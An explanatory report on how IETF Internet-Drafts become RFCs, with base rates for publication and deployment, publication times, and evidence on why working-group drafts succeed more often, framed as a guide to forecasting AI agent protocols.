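# How often proposed Internet protocols are adopted, and what that implies for AI agent protocols

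## How does a proposal become an Internet standard, and what counts as success?

Internet protocols are the shared formats and rules that let computers from different makers exchange data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes most of the standards for them. Anyone may take part in its work and submit a proposal as a working document called an Internet-Draft. Finished documents join a permanent numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which began in 1969 and had passed number 9,900 by early 2026.

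Many drafts never become RFCs, and many RFCs describe protocols that hardly anyone runs. These numbers matter now because companies are proposing new protocols for connecting AI agents to tools, data, services and one another, and the record of earlier proposals is one of the few guides to how many of these will last. To interpret that record, we need to know the stages a proposal goes through and have a definition of success that goes beyond publication.

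### One document from draft to RFC

DNS over HTTPS (DoH) is a convenient case to follow because the document history of the IETF's *DNS Queries over HTTPS (DoH)* (2018) has a date for almost every step. Before opening a website, a browser looks up the site's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). DoH sends that query over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol browsers already use for web pages, so others on the network path cannot easily read or alter it.

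The proposal began as two individual drafts, which authors put forward without the backing of a group. By convention, the file name of an individual draft includes an author's surname, in this case Paul Hoffman's. Individual drafts have no formal standing. Salz and Bradner (2026) write in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft rewrite of rules from 1996, that drafts may turn into standards-track documents "or they may sink from sight". A draft expires after six months unless someone revises it, and each revision restarts the six-month period.

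The next step is adoption by a working group, a team that the IETF charters for a defined programme of work. *Handling and Adoption of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel, Crocker and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual process. The chairs ask on the group's public mailing list whether it should take on the draft, allow at least two weeks for replies, and judge whether there is "rough consensus", which means clear and strong agreement short of unanimity. If the group adopts the draft, its authors give up control of the text. They usually continue to edit it, but any change of substance needs the group's agreement. Adoption commits the group to spend time on the draft but does not guarantee publication.

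The DoH group published its first version on 28 October 2017 under a new name, which began with "draft-ietf-doh" in place of the surname. Twelve more versions followed in eight months. Among other things, members argued over whether a failed DNS lookup should count as an HTTP error, and decided that it should not. They also argued over whether to keep the existing binary message format or design a readable one, and they kept the old format but left room for others. A working group normally ends this phase with its own last call. The IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* explains that this call establishes consensus that the document is ready to move on.

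On 3 July 2018 the document went to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of area directors who each oversee a field of the IETF's work. The IESG then opened another last call, this time to the whole IETF, from 25 July to 8 August. This last call must run for at least two weeks if a proposed standard comes from a working group, and at least four if it comes from elsewhere, such as through an area director's sponsorship. Specialists reviewed the text for security and for its effects on data transport, and the security reviewer found issues. In the ballot three area directors voted yes and eleven recorded "no objection", most of them with comments. The editors posted a revised version on 16 August, and the IESG approved it four days later.

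Approved documents go to the professional editors of the RFC Production Center. According to the IETF's guidance for authors, they correct the language, check the references and then ask every author for final approval. The approval stage was long called AUTH48, after the 48 hours that authors nominally had, but for DoH it took ten days. The IETF published the document as RFC 8484 on 19 October 2018.

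That makes 356 days from the first working-group version, which is quick. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that RFCs published in 2020 had taken an average of 1,170 days from first draft to publication, up from 469 days in 2001. The comparison makes DoH look slightly faster than it was, because they count from the first draft and Hoffman's individual drafts came before October 2017.

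It is debatable whether the extra time improves RFCs much. Geoff Huston, who co-authored a draft on the unreliability of packet fragmentation, complained in APNIC's *The making of an RFC in today's IETF* (2020) that the text still contained errors after 29 months and 22 revisions. This is one author's account of one document. Huston also argues more broadly that early RFCs were often commentary on software that already ran, whereas later ones prescribe what software should do. If so, publication is now weaker evidence that anyone has a working implementation.

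### What an RFC number means

DoH was published as a Proposed Standard, the lower of the two current standards-track levels. An RFC can instead have one of several other statuses, which differ sharply in how much prior use they require. The descriptions below follow Salz and Bradner's draft.

| Status | What it covers | Prior use required? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Standard | Entry level of the standards track: a stable, reviewed specification | Usually not, though the IESG may ask for it |
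| Internet Standard | Upper level of the standards track | Yes: at least two independent, interoperating implementations, with widespread deployment |
| Best Current Practice | Recommended ways of running networks, or the IETF itself | No |
| Experimental | Specifications from research or development work | No |
| Informational | Material of general interest to the Internet community | No |
| Historic | Specifications that newer ones have replaced, or that are obsolete for another reason | Not applicable |

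A specification must stay at Proposed Standard for at least six months before it can move up, and no one is required to request the promotion. In May 2026 the IETF still listed Hoffman and McManus (2018), *DNS Queries over HTTPS (DoH)*, as a Proposed Standard. Yet DoH was in use even before it became an RFC. Schwartz (2018), in *Document Shepherd Writeup for “DNS Queries over HTTPS”*, the cover note sent to the IESG, reported a large-scale deployment by the network company Cloudflare, experiments by Mozilla and Google, and seven independent implementations. Formal rank is therefore a poor measure of use, and a study that counted only Internet Standards as successes would miss DoH.

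RFCs also enter the series through different "streams", each with its own approving body. The IETF stream carries working-group documents and individual drafts sponsored by an area director. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) publishes longer-term research, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) publishes on the Internet's long-range technical direction. The Independent stream takes documents that fall outside the other three. *The RFC Series and RFC Editor*, by Housley and Daigle, explains that only the IETF stream can approve standards-track or Best Current Practice documents. That stream also publishes Informational and Experimental documents, so an RFC from it is not necessarily on the standards track. *RFC Editor Model (Version 3)*, by Hoffman and Rossi, describes a newer Editorial stream, which is used only for policies about the series itself.

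All RFCs are numbered in the same series, whether or not they are standards, and this has misled people for decades. In *Not All RFCs are Standards*, Huitema, Postel and Crocker (1995) described the belief that publication as an RFC confers recognition as a "regrettably well spread misconception", and compared RFC publication to publication in an ordinary journal. They worried that vendors might claim conformance to an informational document and that customers might believe they were buying a standard. They still defended the single series, because they thought a specification in real use was better in a public archive than in a private one. Internet Standards also receive an STD number, which identifies the protocol and may cover several RFCs.

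### Deployment, success and failure

Deployment here means real use of a protocol by its intended audience, rather than publication or a trial. The IETF does not make browser companies or network operators install anything, and McQuistin and colleagues give this voluntary deployment as the reason many RFCs are not widely implemented. Governments sometimes push for deployment. Japan, for example, offered economic incentives for IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's basic addressing protocol.

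The most useful definition of success comes from *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), an Informational RFC that the IAB produced from eight case studies. Thaler and Aboba judge a protocol by comparing its actual use with its design space, which is defined by purpose and scale. Purpose is the range of jobs its designers had in mind, and scale is the size of deployment they expected.

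- A successful protocol serves its original purpose at the scale its designers intended. DHCP, which automatically gives each machine on a network its address and settings, is an example. Each organisation runs it inside its own network, and that was the aim.
- A "wildly successful" protocol far exceeds its original goals in purpose, scale or both. HTTP began as a way to fetch web pages and now also carries traffic between programs and through firewalls.
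- A failed protocol lacks mainstream implementations, or has them without deployment, or has deployment without use. Inter-domain multicast, a method for sending one stream to many receivers across networks with different operators, had not met its design goals after a long trial. Multicast within a single network link did far better.

Every new protocol shows all three signs of failure, so Thaler and Aboba advise waiting about 5 to 10 years before calling an average protocol a failure. Any count that includes recent RFCs will wrongly classify some slow starters as failures. By their advice, a protocol published in 2025 should not be called a failure before 2030.

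Thaler and Aboba acknowledge that a protocol can meet its goals without wide deployment, but they require both for success, which makes it harder for specialised protocols with small audiences to qualify. They set no numerical threshold for "widely deployed". They count ARP, which matches Internet addresses to hardware addresses on a local network, as a success, although its wide use was almost entirely on Ethernet, a narrower role than its designers planned. Two careful people could therefore classify the same list of RFCs differently, which probably explains some of the variation between published success rates.

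### Base rates and the chain of stages

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that ended in a given outcome. The past cases chosen for comparison are the reference class, and the choice is rarely obvious. In November 2017 a forecaster could have compared DoH with all Internet-Drafts, with working-group drafts, or with working-group drafts that already had software. Narrower classes resemble DoH more closely, but the number of examples falls quickly. McQuistin and colleagues had success labels for 251 RFCs, but only 155 of those also had detailed records in the IETF's database.

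For a new individual draft that takes the working-group route, the chance of ending in wide use as an RFC is a product of three conditional probabilities, each of them the chance of passing one stage given that the draft has passed the earlier ones:

P(adopted, published and deployed) = P(adopted) × P(published | adopted) × P(deployed | adopted and published)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors post 1,000 individual drafts, working groups adopt 200 of them, 120 of the 200 become RFCs, and 40 of the 120 come into wide use. The three factors are 200/1,000, 120/200 and 40/120. Their product is 40/1,000, or 0.04, because each numerator cancels the next denominator.

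Mixing up the denominators produces large errors. Applying the last rate, one in three, to a brand-new draft overstates its chances about eightfold. The opposite mistake is to multiply the share of all drafts that become RFCs (120 in 1,000) by the adoption rate again, even though that share already accounts for adoption. This gives a final estimate of 0.8%, which is five times too low. Once a draft has passed a stage, that stage's factor in the calculation becomes 1.

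Dividing a year's RFCs by the drafts submitted that year does not give a publication rate. McQuistin and colleagues report that contributors submitted 7,547 drafts in 2020 and the IETF produced 309 RFCs, a ratio of 4.1% (own calculation). But the RFCs of 2020 began as drafts more than three years earlier on average, so the two counts cover different documents. The 7,547 also probably counts each revision separately, since Huston found only 1,866 current drafts in the repository that August, according to the APNIC article. A sound rate requires following the drafts first posted in a given period until each has become an RFC or been abandoned.

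Renaming also distorts the count. DoH had three draft names, two individual and one from the working group, and produced one RFC. Counting by file name gives a success rate of one in three, even though the idea was published as an RFC. Similarly, the IETF's database marks the individual version of the process rewrite, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2025), as "Expired & archived", although its text continues under the working group's name. Anyone measuring the first stage has to link such drafts to their replacements, or they will count adoptions as failures.

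The product also leaves out protocols that come into use without ever becoming RFCs. A full account adds them:

P(deployed) = P(published) × P(deployed | published) + P(not published) × P(deployed | not published)

The second term can be large. Thaler and Aboba observe that many of the protocols they studied started outside the IETF, which improved them only after their initial success was certain. HTTP and SSH, the standard tool for secure remote login, both had users before they had an IETF specification. For a protocol that already has users when its first draft appears, the publication rate of drafts is a poor guide to whether people will keep using it.

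## How many Internet-Drafts become RFCs?

About one Internet-Draft in five becomes an RFC. In *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, Huston (2024) counted 8,225 RFCs and 39,719 drafts since 1 June 1989, a ratio of 21%. The drafts include individual proposals that nobody took up as well as documents that working groups developed for years, which are much more likely to become RFCs.

In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) counted individual and working-group drafts separately. They were studying whether prominent authors' names help a draft, so they tracked drafts from 2000 to 2003 with two to five authors, counting each draft and its revisions once. Of the 3,719 individual drafts, 6.9% became RFCs, compared with 46.8% of the 1,326 working-group drafts, and the rest expired.

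Pooling the two groups gives a figure to compare with Huston's (own calculation):

- Individual drafts: 0.069 × 3,719 ≈ 257 RFCs
- Working-group drafts: 0.468 × 1,326 ≈ 621 RFCs
- Together: 878 / 5,045 ≈ 17%

Working-group drafts were about a quarter of the sample and produced about 70% of its RFCs. The rate for the whole sample is close to Huston's 21%, although the two counts cover different drafts. Simcoe and Waguespack excluded drafts with one author or with six or more for the purposes of their experiment, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the rate.

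A third count gives a much higher figure. In a 2011 message to the IETF mailing list, *Re: possibly entertaining statistics*, a participant analysed a data file from Jari Arkko, later the IETF chair, and found that 5,525 of 8,391 documents (66%) had become RFCs. The file cannot have covered all drafts, since Simcoe and Waguespack found 5,045 in four years even after their exclusions. It probably held mainly documents that had already reached the IESG. If so, the 66% figure does not indicate a new draft's chances of becoming an RFC.

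### What distorts the counts

Renaming has the largest effect, because a draft that a working group adopts can count as a failure under its old name. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) traced 20 randomly chosen RFCs back to their first drafts. Sixteen came from working groups, and 14 of those (70% of the sample) had begun as individual drafts. If 70% of all RFCs since 1989 left one extra name behind, and Huston's total includes those names, about 5,760 of the 39,719 drafts would be duplicates, and the publication rate would rise from 21% to 24% (own calculation). The full correction would be larger, because working-group drafts that failed also left old names behind.

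Renaming also changes what the 6.9% means. Simcoe and Waguespack describe individual drafts as reaching publication through a separate submission to the RFC Editor, without a working group. An individual draft that a group adopted therefore probably counts as expired under its old name, and any later publication counts towards the 46.8%. If so, 6.9% is the chance of publication without adoption, and the chance by either route is higher. That combined chance would be at most 24% (878/3,719, own calculation), if every working-group draft in the sample had grown out of one of the 3,719 individual drafts. The true figure for those years was probably well below 24%, because Simcoe and Waguespack write that individual drafts did not commonly become working-group drafts.

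Unfinished drafts matter less over such a long period. In February 2024 the repository held 2,185 current drafts, whose outcomes were not yet known. Leaving them out of Huston's total puts the share that became RFCs at 22%, and assuming that all of them succeed puts it at 26% (own calculations). Unfinished drafts distort a count limited to recent years far more, because most of the drafts that will eventually succeed are still in progress. Simcoe and Waguespack dropped drafts from 2004 partly for this reason.

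The misleading 4% ratio for 2020 counts revisions as separate drafts, which explains most of the gap between it and Huston's 21%. Huston reports in his slides that the average current draft has six versions. Dividing the 7,547 submissions of 2020 by six gives about 1,260 drafts. The year's 309 RFCs equal 25% of that number (own calculation), which is within the range of the other estimates. Huston's total of 39,719 cannot be a count of revisions, because he reports about 350 submissions in an ordinary month since 2012, and twelve years at that rate would exceed his total.

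One in five is therefore a reasonable historical rate for drafts of all kinds, and one in four is plausible if each proposal is counted once. A better estimate would track what eventually happened to one year's drafts, and the IETF's Datatracker database now holds most of the data needed. *Analysing Internet Standards Development Organisation Data* (Perkins, 2026) lists the database's contents, including the date of every revision and which draft replaced which. Perkins warns that the older data are much less complete and that reconstructing a document's history is "non-trivial". Drafts from 2018 would be a good choice, since they have had eight years to finish. In 2021, Huitema proposed statistics on abandoned drafts as a next step, and these would still fill the main gap in the evidence.

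### How long publication takes

The time from first draft to RFC has grown considerably since the 1990s. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days (3.2 years) in 2020. Huitema compared random samples of 20 RFCs from each of three years and found that most of the increase came before 2008.

| Year of publication | Fastest quarter took at most (days) | Median (days) | Slowest quarter took at least (days) |
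|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 169 | 365 | 442 |
| 2008 | 869 | 1,081 | 1,675 |
| 2018 | 715 | 1,221 | 1,537 |

Huitema cautions that samples of 20 are too small for general statistics, and the difference between 2008 and 2018 could easily be due to chance. But the 2018 median is close to the 2020 figure from McQuistin and colleagues, who used records of thousands of RFCs.

Most of the time it takes to produce an RFC is spent before the IETF-wide last call. In Huitema's 2018 sample, the average RFC took 1,172 days, of which 948 came before that call, 117 went on IETF and IESG review, and 118 on editing and final approval. The 948 days consisted of 285 before a working group adopted the draft and 663 after. After adoption, the average draft therefore took about 900 more days, or two and a half years, to become an RFC (own calculation). These averages include three documents from the Independent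 stream, for which Huitema used the nearest equivalent stages.

Individual cases vary widely. An extension for running WebSockets (two-way web connections) over HTTP/2 took 327 days. Version 1.3 of TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, took 1,576 days, even though it began as a working-group document and never had to wait for adoption. Huitema attributes this to its complexity, since participants tested several implementations and researchers formally verified the design. The slowest document in the sample took 2,358 days. The TLS group did not reach consensus on it, and its author then took it to the Independent stream.

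McQuistin and colleagues found that the time to publication correlated strongly with the number of versions before publication. It did not correlate strongly with the number of documents an RFC cited or requirements it set, although both had increased. The median page count had stayed stable, so longer documents do not explain the slowdown. The researchers suggest that authors spend more time in discussion. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 people rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015. This fits Huitema's finding that working groups account for a large share of the time, though it does not establish whether more discussion causes the delay or the reverse.

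#### Huston's "6 to 8 years"

Huston's 2024 slides give 6 to 8 years as the time to produce an RFC, about twice what the other two studies found, but don't explain the method. In Huitema's samples, only one of the 20 RFCs from 2018 and three from 2008 took more than six years, and none in any sampled year took as long as seven.

The estimates mostly agree about the past but differ for recent years. Huston also says that publication takes about four times as long as it did 20 years earlier, which implies 1.5 to 2 years in about 2004. McQuistin and colleagues report 1.3 years for 2001, rising after that. For Huston's recent figure to be a median, the time to publication would have had to almost double between 2020 and early 2024, after growing two and a half times over the previous 19 years.

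Other evidence from those years points to a smaller change. The average age of current drafts rose by 10%, from 747 days in August 2020 (according to Huston's column of that month) to 825 days in February 2024 (according to his slides). This is weak evidence, because the repository is full of young drafts that will never become RFCs, but the average would probably have risen more if the time to publication had doubled. Huston may have used a mean, which a few very old documents can pull upwards, or traced documents back to their predecessors. Until someone publishes a count for 2021 onwards, three to four years is the better assumption for a typical RFC, and six or more for a slow one.

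A subject that needs a new working group may take longer, because the first drafts often appear before the group exists. Rose and Crocker (2002), in *Toward a Quantitative Analysis of IETF Productivity*, studied 75 groups chartered from February 1997 onwards and found a median of 741 days from charter to first RFC. Groups in the transport area took 473 days, while the five in routing took 1,227. The true median was probably higher, because they appear to have counted some unfinished waits as if they had ended in an RFC. They list times of more than 1,000 days for two groups that had published nothing. Their data also come from a period when documents moved through the IETF much faster than they do now.

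### Draft volumes in 2025 and 2026

More new drafts are now being submitted. Huston reported a steady 50 to 80 a month since about 2003, except in months with IETF meetings, when submissions jump. Two official activity reports, *IETF 124 proceedings* (IETF, 2025) and *IETF 125 proceedings* (IETF, 2026), give totals for the two most recent periods with published counts. The second period was four weeks longer, so the table converts the totals to 30-day rates (own calculations).

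| | 19 July to 1 November 2025 | 1 November 2025 to 14 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New drafts, total | 481 | 733 |
| New drafts per 30 days | 137 | 165 |
| New drafts per 30 days, without the four weeks before the meeting | 93 | 139 |
| IESG approvals per 30 days | 16 | 16 |
| RFCs per 30 days | 17 | 12 |

The overall rate of new drafts rose by 20% from the first period to the second. Almost all of the increase came outside the usual rush in the four weeks before a meeting, which brought 243 new drafts in the first period and 246 in the second. In the quieter weeks the rate rose by half, to well above Huston's range, but the comparison is loose because Huston counted by calendar month. Two periods are also too few to separate a trend from seasonal variation.

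RFC output has not kept up with the flow of new drafts. The 114 RFCs published in the two periods amount to about 175 a year, compared with 208 in 2018 and 309 in 2020. The drop between the two periods may reflect timing in the editing stage, because the IESG approved documents at the same rate in both. Over the eight months, it announced 125 approvals while 1,214 new drafts arrived. If both rates continued for years, only about one new draft in ten would eventually become an RFC, half the historical rate (own calculation). This is a projection rather than a measurement of any one year's drafts, because most drafts approved in these months date from years earlier. The rate could recover if working groups and the IESG learn to process more documents.

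AI writing tools are a possible cause of the increase, since they make a plausible draft much easier to produce. In the IETF mailing list thread *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, one participant wrote that AI had written most of a recent guidelines draft, which the participant had then reviewed and improved. Others in the thread discussed asking authors to declare AI use when they submit. One objected that the people with the worst AI-written drafts would lie, for instance because an employer pays a bonus for each RFC.

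*Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026), a presentation to RASPRG, the IRTF group that studies how standards bodies work, is the best attempt to measure AI writing. Jiménez's tool takes an excerpt from each draft, calculates statistics such as average word length and vocabulary variety, and gives these and the text to four language models. The models score the writing for uniformity, hedging, specificity, depth and originality, and the tool combines their scores. In 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026, Jiménez found a limited amount of machine-like style, which did not seem to be growing, but cautioned that it was early to say.

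This result cannot show how many drafts AI wrote. Technical prose can look machine-made because it is formal, and so can text by people writing in a second language. Groups with abstract topics, such as AI and network management, also scored higher than groups that specify exact message formats. The models likely missed some AI-written text too. Jiménez set them to lean towards "probably human" and considers the results too lenient, and a carefully edited draft may show little trace of AI. The evidence fits Jiménez's view that AI use is becoming more common but people probably revise the text before submitting it.

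Growing participation could also explain part of the increase. About 1,900 people took part in the IETF's July 2026 meeting, the most since December 2000, and more participants would probably write more drafts even without AI. Whatever the cause, if submissions rise and approvals don't, a smaller share of drafts will become RFCs. A forecast for a 2026 draft should therefore start somewhat below the historical rate of one in five and depend heavily on whether a working group has adopted the draft.

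## Why do working-group drafts do so much better?

In the early 2000s, 46.8% of working-group drafts became RFCs, compared with 6.9% of individual drafts. Adoption by a working group may help a draft by giving it reviewers, editors and attention, or groups may mostly adopt drafts that would have succeeded anyway. Both explanations are probably partly true, and no study has cleanly separated them. A forecaster can largely ignore the difference, since an adopted draft has roughly even odds either way. But the difference matters to a company deciding whether to campaign for a working group to adopt its protocol, because the campaign is only worth the effort if adoption itself helps.

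### How a group decides on adoption

*Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (RFC 7221; Farrel and Crocker, 2014) is the IETF's current guide to adoption. It describes common practice and sets no binding rules. In their proposed revision, Farrel and colleagues list questions for participants to consider, including whether the group's charter calls for such a document and whether the topic is in scope. Other questions concern the draft's usefulness, its clarity, known patent claims and conflicts with other IETF work. The draft need not contain a complete solution.

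Before a working group adopts a draft, participants should ask whether the group is likely to finish it in good time, and the chairs judge whether there is enough interest to make that likely. Adoption is therefore partly a prediction that the draft will be published. If chairs predict this at all well, adopted drafts will be published more often than others even if adoption itself doesn't help them.

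The IETF starts screening work before there is any draft to adopt. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), a draft rewrite of the existing rules, describes the tests for creating a working group. Area directors consider whether the goals are achievable, whether end users seem to want the result, and whether more than one vendor is interested. They also look for one or two dozen people who will take part. A draft that fits the group's charter therefore addresses a problem the IETF has already decided to work on.

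Some working-group drafts never go through an adoption call. Chairs can create documents "by fiat", for example by splitting one draft into two, and a group can write a draft from scratch. Simcoe and Waguespack say working-group drafts are often "commissioned" as part of a technical agenda that is very likely to produce a standard. That may describe the drafts' topics better than their texts, since most working-group RFCs in Huitema's 2018 sample began as individual drafts.

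There are also good reasons to think that adoption helps. According to Farrel and colleagues, chairs choose a draft's editors and can replace them, for example if they stop working. If work stalls because few people are interested, the chairs can ask for volunteers to write detailed reviews. The group may withdraw the draft if these efforts keep failing. Someone writing an individual draft has to find reviewers and new editors alone.

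However, a draft can become an RFC without working-group adoption, as Farrel and Crocker's own guide did. The proposed revision by Farrel and colleagues was still an individual draft when it expired in September 2025.

### How much the authors' records explain

Working-group drafts tend to have more experienced authors, which could explain some of their success. The averages in the table are from Simcoe and Waguespack's sample.

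| | Individual drafts | Working-group drafts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author has chaired a working group | 26% | 50% |
| At least one author has an earlier RFC | 44% | 77% |
| Authors come from more than one organisation | 35% | 56% |
| Email lists that discussed the draft (average) | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Versions posted (average) | 1.9 | 4.5 |

The first three rows describe the authors, so adoption is unlikely to have caused those differences. The differences in the last two rows could be effects of adoption, signs of a promising draft, or both.

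Authors' records account for about 4 to 7 percentage points of the 40-point gap between working-group and individual drafts, according to a rough estimate from the study's statistical models (own calculation). The models measure authors' past RFCs on a logarithmic scale, on which working-group drafts score 0.76 higher on average. Each unit on that scale goes with a publication rate 4.0 percentage points higher among individual drafts and 9.4 points higher among working-group drafts. Multiplying these by 0.76 gives 3 to 7 points, and the larger number of chairs adds less than one.

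The remaining 33 or more points must have other causes. Some of the gap exists because an adopted draft has already survived a stage at which many others fail. Demand for the topic and the working group's help probably matter too, but these averages cannot separate their effects.

### The "et al" experiment

Simcoe and Waguespack found a way to isolate one possible benefit, the attention of other participants. The IETF announced each new draft in an email that gave its title, authors, date and abstract. Clerks typed these announcements by hand, and from 1999 they sometimes replaced some of the authors' names with "et al" or left them out. The clerks said they tried to include every name but often gave up when they were busy, typically just before an IETF meeting. The records support this, with the use of "et al" rising sharply before each meeting. The clerks usually copied the first announcement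 for later versions of a draft, so they repeated any omissions.

Some of the missing names belonged to current or former working-group chairs, who are well known in the IETF. Anyone could still find the full list of names on the draft's front page. If the clerks' choices were unrelated to a draft's quality, drafts with a chair's name missing should have been about as good as drafts with a chair's name visible. Any difference in their publication rates would then come from how readers responded to the name.

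One complication is that drafts posted in the rush before a meeting may be less polished and have more competition for readers. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore used a method called difference in differences. They took the fall in the publication rate when a chair's name was missing and subtracted the fall when only other authors' names were missing. Their equation, with the constant written out, is:

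RFCᵢ = β₀ + β₁HiddenChairᵢ + β₂Chairᵢ + β₃EtAlᵢ + λₜ + δXᵢ + εᵢ

- RFCᵢ is 1 if draft i became an RFC and 0 if it did not.
- Chairᵢ is 1 if any author had ever chaired a working group.
- EtAlᵢ is 1 if the announcement left out any author.
- HiddenChairᵢ is 1 if the draft had a chair among its authors but the announcement named none.
- λₜ allows for changes from one IETF meeting to the next, Xᵢ stands for features such as length and number of authors, and εᵢ is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

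The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of hiding a chair's name. In the simplest version, which leaves out λₜ and Xᵢ, the baseline publication rate β₀ for individual drafts was 5.5%. A chair among the authors added 10.1 percentage points, "et al" subtracted 5.1, and hiding the chair's name subtracted another 6.6. The table shows the publication rates these figures imply (own calculation).

| Individual drafts | All authors named | Names missing | Fall |
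|---|---|---|---|
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 points |
| Chair among the authors, hidden if names are missing | 15.6% | 3.9% | 11.7 points |

The two falls differ by 6.6 points, about two-thirds of the 10.1-point advantage of having a chair as an author. Much of that advantage therefore seems to have come from readers seeing a chair's name, rather than from chairs writing better drafts.

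The most likely reason is that working-group drafts get more attention. About 80 new or revised drafts arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, and few people could have read them all. Drafts with a chair among the authors came up on more email lists and went through more versions, but both advantages shrank by more than two-thirds when the announcement left out the chair's name. The number of email replies also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

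Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that readers used well-known names as a guide to quality, so favouring those names was not necessarily unfair. If reviewers had let weak drafts through because a chair wrote them, later authors should have cited the resulting RFCs less often. Other RFCs cited them more often, while patent citations showed no clear difference and the results for academic articles were inconclusive.

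#### Working-group drafts

Among working-group drafts, hiding a chair's name made almost no difference, with an estimated gain of 0.1 points. Simcoe and Waguespack suggest that groups already give these drafts attention, so readers do not need a famous name to pick them out. If that is right, adoption gives little-known authors the attention that prominent authors get anyway.

This result is weaker than it looks. Only about 54 working-group drafts had a hidden chair, and the standard error was 8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 16 (own calculations). That range easily includes the 6.6-point loss found among individual drafts. Working-group drafts with any name missing also had a publication rate about 11 points lower, even after adjusting for how close the next meeting was, so the rush before meetings does not easily explain the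 difference.

### How reliable the experiment is

Clerks hid a chair's name on 127 individual drafts, and five of those (3.9%) became RFCs. Without the 6.6-point loss, about 13 would have (own calculation), so the main result depends on only about eight drafts.

It is also unclear whether readers were responding to an author's role as chair or to their publication record. When Simcoe and Waguespack controlled for draft authors' past RFCs and other factors, the effect of hiding a chair's name shrank from 6.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hiding the names of authors with many past RFCs still lowered the publication rate. Chairs tend to have published a lot, so readers may have recognised productive authors and cared little about who had been a chair.

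An earlier version from 2008, which Simcoe and Waguespack wrote with Lee Fleming, contains a simpler comparison of individual drafts by two or three authors, one of them a chair who was not listed first. Of the 242 drafts that named the chair, 13% became RFCs, compared with 4% of the 54 where "et al" hid the chair's name. Among similar drafts without a chair, "et al" made almost no difference (6% without it and 5% with it). That conflicts with the 5.1-point fall in the later version, but the extra loss from hiding a chair is similar in both, at about 8 points in the 2008 version and 6.6 in the later one.

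The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain and varies more when the sample or the method changes. When the 2008 analysis included drafts with four authors, the effect fell to 2 points, about a third of the advantage of having a chair, and was no longer statistically significant. The 2009 version put that share at two-thirds. The final version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011, in *Management Science*), raised it to as much as three-quarters and again reported no effect for drafts that had already passed a screening.

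The sample may have two flaws. Clerks usually kept the first author's name, so a hidden chair was generally a later author who may have contributed less to the draft. Simcoe and Waguespack allowed for the chair's place in the author list and found similar but less precise results. It is also unclear whether they excluded single-author drafts, because an appendix table counts 1,554 of these among the 3,719 individual drafts. If the table is right, the 6.9% publication rate includes single-author drafts. These drafts would also have affected the baseline in the simplest model, because their announcements never carried "et al".

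The experiment changed who could see a name, not which drafts a group adopted. The only direct evidence on adoption is in the 2008 version, where Simcoe and Waguespack found that working groups adopted 2% of the 54 drafts with a hidden chair and 3% of those with a visible one. The 2% is a single draft, so the comparison shows very little.

Those adoption rates also look too low. If groups had adopted 3% of all 3,719 individual drafts, those would make up only about 110 of the 1,326 working-group drafts, or 8% (own calculation). In Huitema's small 2018 sample, 88% of the working-group RFCs had begun as individual drafts. Practice may have changed, but the 2008 count probably also missed some drafts that changed names when groups adopted them.

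### Experienced authors and large companies

Experienced people write many published RFCs, often with newcomers. McQuistin and colleagues found that the most senior author of an RFC had usually taken part in the IETF for more than ten years and the most junior for less than five. About 30% of each year's authors had never written an RFC before. Nearly 65% of senior authors received emails from more than ten of the IETF's experienced participants, while nearly 55% of junior authors heard from fewer than ten. This fits the idea that known authors attract attention. But the data cover only published RFCs, so we can't tell from them whether experienced authors succeed more often.

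The same problem affects the figures on companies. The ten most common affiliations accounted for 35.4% of RFC authors in 2020, up from 25.6% in 2001. Cisco had about 12% of authors, Huawei 7.1% and Google 3.8%. But a company with 12% of the authors has an advantage only if it contributes less than 12% of the drafts. A company's share of drafts is hard to measure, partly because people type their affiliations into a free-text field in many different ways, as the *Report from the IAB Workshop on Analyzing IETF Data (AID) 2021* notes.

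Support from several organisations may matter more than the size of any one of them, though the evidence is thin. In Simcoe and Waguespack's 2008 analysis, individual drafts with authors from more than one organisation had a publication rate 6 percentage points higher than those from a single organisation. Most of that advantage disappeared when the announcement named authors from only one organisation. Once the model included chairs and past RFCs, the advantage fell to 2 points, and the effect of naming only one organisation was no longer statistically significant.

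No later study appears to predict which individual drafts working groups will adopt. The closest is a research proposal, *The Impact of Continuity*, in which Griwodz, Islam and Welzl plan to use email archives to find out why drafts fail. They would distinguish authors who gave up early from those who were asked for more work and those who faced outright opposition. They also ask whether senior authors face less resistance, but warn that a higher success rate among them would be hard to interpret, because senior people have more chances to test an idea informally before posting a draft.

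## How many RFCs are widely deployed?

About 60% of standards-track RFCs come into wide use, according to the best available estimate. *Network Technology Adoption* (Guérin, 2018), a set of slides on research by Guérin and several colleagues, reports that figure for a random sample of 200 RFCs. The IETF had published about 3,300 standards-track RFCs by then. The researchers counted an RFC as a success if its target audience had widely adopted it. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 67% (own calculation).

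The 60% estimate leaves out Informational and Experimental RFCs, many of which contain nothing to deploy. Standards-track documents made up 46% of all RFCs in April 2016, according to APNIC's *IETF 95* (2016). The 21% of drafts that become RFCs includes every kind of RFC, so multiplying 21% by 60% would overstate a draft's chances of becoming a widely used standard.

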